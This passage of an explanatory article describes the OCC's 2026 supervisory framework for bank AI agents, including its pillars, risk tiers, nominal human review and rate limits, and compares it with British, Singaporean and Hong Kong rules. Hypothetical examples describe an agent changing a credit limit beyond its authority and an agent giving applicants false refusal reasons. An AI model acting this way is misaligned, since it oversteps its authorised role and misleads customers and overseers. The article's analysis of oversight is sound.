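The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as new and fast-changing. It covers a statistical model that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default at 12%, and a machine-learning model that finds its own patterns in payment records, but not an AI agent that reads the applicant's bank statements, writes a report and refuses the loan. The agent may be the hardest of the three to test. The agencies leave each bank to determine suitable controls for such systems through its general risk management. An opinion piece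 in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many of their concerns about agents by themselves.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including agents. There was no sign of it by late November 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three agencies, has published its own request, which mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

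### The OCC's framework for AI agents

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Its bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new name for AI, so "super intelligence" here includes ordinary chatbots and agents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and notes that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

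In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) groups sixteen topics under six "pillars". An agent that decides credit-card applications shows what they involve:

| Pillar | What an examiner might ask about the agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | May it only approve new cards, or also raise the limits on existing ones? |
| Risk | What would happen if it approved a group of fraudsters? |
| Control | What prevents it from exceeding its authority or misusing customers' data? |
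| Oversight | Who monitors it, and which executive is accountable for it? |
| Resilience | Could staff process applications if the bank had to switch it off? |
| Assurance | What tests and audits show that the controls still work? |

The central principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less weight given to how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple program with authority to make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight Capital, for example, lost more than $460 million through old trading code that did not use machine learning.

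The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reproduces them with the OCC's examples:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; large effects that are hard or impossible to reverse | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments, releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
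| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summarising documents for a credit memo |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The same AI lending software could fall into either of two tiers, depending on how a bank uses it. It belongs in the top tier if it approves or refuses applicants in real time, and in the second if it assists an underwriter. Neither classification prohibits the use. The top tier's description explicitly includes autonomous systems, so the OCC expects some banks to run them.

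The tiers are only illustrations. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that they come with no required scoring formula or fixed set of controls. Examiners consider factors such as whether the bank can reverse the decision and how much customer data the system can reach. They may also consider whether the bank can trace a result to its reasons well enough to explain a refusal, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes. A lender needs those reasons anyway to comply with Regulation B.

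### When a person counts as oversight

Because human involvement helps determine a system's tier, a bank might try to lower the tier by adding a clerk who approves everything. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC warns in its framework against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", and records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight was effective. A clerk who confirms 300 decisions a day lacks the information and time to assess each one. The National Law Review says a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and the capacity to reject or stop what the system does.

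Someone who only monitors a system must also be able to intervene in practice. Suppose a payment agent sends 20 payments a minute, averaging $5,000 each, and the person monitoring it takes six minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The agent will have sent 120 wrong payments, worth $600,000. If the bank limits the agent to two payments a minute, it will send only 12 in that time, worth $60,000. Greenberg Traurig mentions such rate limits among the framework's controls, along with switches that shut an agent down and fallback procedures that the bank has tested.

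If a bank authorises an agent only to recommend credit limits and the agent changes one itself, examiners may treat this as a failure of control even if the new limit is sensible, because a sensible limit doesn't show that the bank would have prevented a bad one. British regulators likewise look at the steps a manager took to prevent a breach, but they must show that those steps were not reasonable.

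Testing an AI agent once may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour can change with a new prompt or a supplier's update. An agent that a bank validated in January could therefore behave differently by March. The bank generally remains accountable even if a supplier developed or hosts the system. Greenberg Traurig adds that the supplier may itself depend on AI from another company that has no contract with the bank.

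Under the framework, a board and senior managers may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the text mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. British law requires banks to name a responsible manager, while American examiners can only check whether a bank has done so.

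### How much force the OCC's framework has

The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners. It creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still read it closely, because it shows what examiners are likely to ask.

Examiners are more limited in how they can act on the answers. Their usual tool is a *matter requiring attention*, a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct. Under standards that the OCC and the FDIC brought into force on 2 November 2026, such a finding requires a breach of banking or related law, or imprudent conduct that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring explain that neither departing from the framework nor the possibility of a future breach is enough.

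Suppose an examiner finds that the person reviewing a bank's lending agent approves everything within seconds. If the agent has sent applicants false reasons for refusing them, the bank has broken the law and the examiner can make a formal finding. If the agent has made no unlawful decisions, the examiner can raise the concern but must show a serious enough financial risk to go further. An agent that handles small loans might never pose such a risk to the bank, even if it could do applicants a lot of harm.

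Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the three agencies to withdraw policy changes that restrict examiners' powers. According to FedScoop, she argued that the changes would leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks. Supporters of a narrower standard can reply that examiners used to take up banks' time with paperwork that had little to do with the banks' safety. Even if they are right about banking in general, the standard suits AI badly because supervisors most need to correct an AI agent's controls before it fails. An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone sees the first loss.

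### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

Britain's closest equivalent to SR 26-2 is the PRA's statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its principles are similar to the American ones, including independent validation and controls in proportion to a model's importance. Unlike under SR 26-2, the bank must choose a senior manager to take overall responsibility for managing model risk, which connects the quality of its models to that manager's personal duty to take reasonable steps. Another difference is that SS1/23 has no general exclusion for generative AI. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, so it could cover an agent that writes a credit report as well as one that calculates a score. SS1/23 sets out expectations, not law, but the PRA has not ruled out criticising banks that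 ignore it.

In Singapore, the central bank has said since 2018 that firms are accountable for the AI models they use, including those they buy. The guidelines it proposed in November 2025 would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, the complexity of the AI and how much they rely on it. A bank that let a model refuse loans by itself would score high on reliance even if the model was simple. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risks, and the bank would match human oversight to those risks. The approach is close to the OCC's, but the guidelines are written for the firms themselves.

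Hong Kong has gone furthest in asking banks to keep a person involved. In August 2024 its banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, issued guidance on generative AI that deals with customers. Under the guidance, boards and senior managers remain accountable for what the systems decide, and banks should keep a human in the loop in the early stages of use to make sure that the output is accurate and not misleading. Since this applies to the early stages, a bank could in principle remove the person later, once it had evidence that the system was reliable.

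Three months later the Securities and Futures Commission, which supervises investment firms, classed the use of language models for investment advice, recommendations or research as high risk. It expects a person to check such output for factual errors before the firm passes it to the user. In its more recent position on agents, described earlier, the commission does not ask for human approval of every output. A firm that wants an agent to advise clients by itself would have to establish how the two positions apply together.

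### Does any supervisor forbid full automation?

None of these authorities imposes a general ban on decisions without human approval. The PRA and ESMA hold managers responsible for automated decisions, which suggests that at least some such decisions are lawful. SR 26-2 covers models but does not specify who must act on their results, and the OCC's top tier includes autonomous systems. Singapore's proposals would vary the amount of human oversight with the risk. Hong Kong's requirements come closest to a ban, but they apply only to particular uses of generative AI, so they do not cover a conventional scoring model that approves a credit card. The strictest requirements for human involvement come from other laws, such as the EU's rules on capital and data protection.

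Managers may keep a human reviewer even where nothing requires it, to protect themselves. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan decisions, an AI system made 400 errors by itself and 472 after a reviewer had checked every case. A manager who removed the reviewer would reduce errors by 72. But if a newspaper then reported one of the remaining 400, she would have to explain why nobody had checked it. With the reviewer in place, she could say that a trained employee had approved the decision, and the reviewer would take the blame.

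Supervisors can weaken this incentive through the evidence they accept. If a manager can show that she compared both arrangements on the bank's own cases, counted the expensive errors separately and checked random samples afterwards, a supervisor could treat that evidence as a better defence than a reviewer's signature. The same comparison would count against her if it showed that reviewers caught the costly mistakes and she had removed the reviewers to save money.
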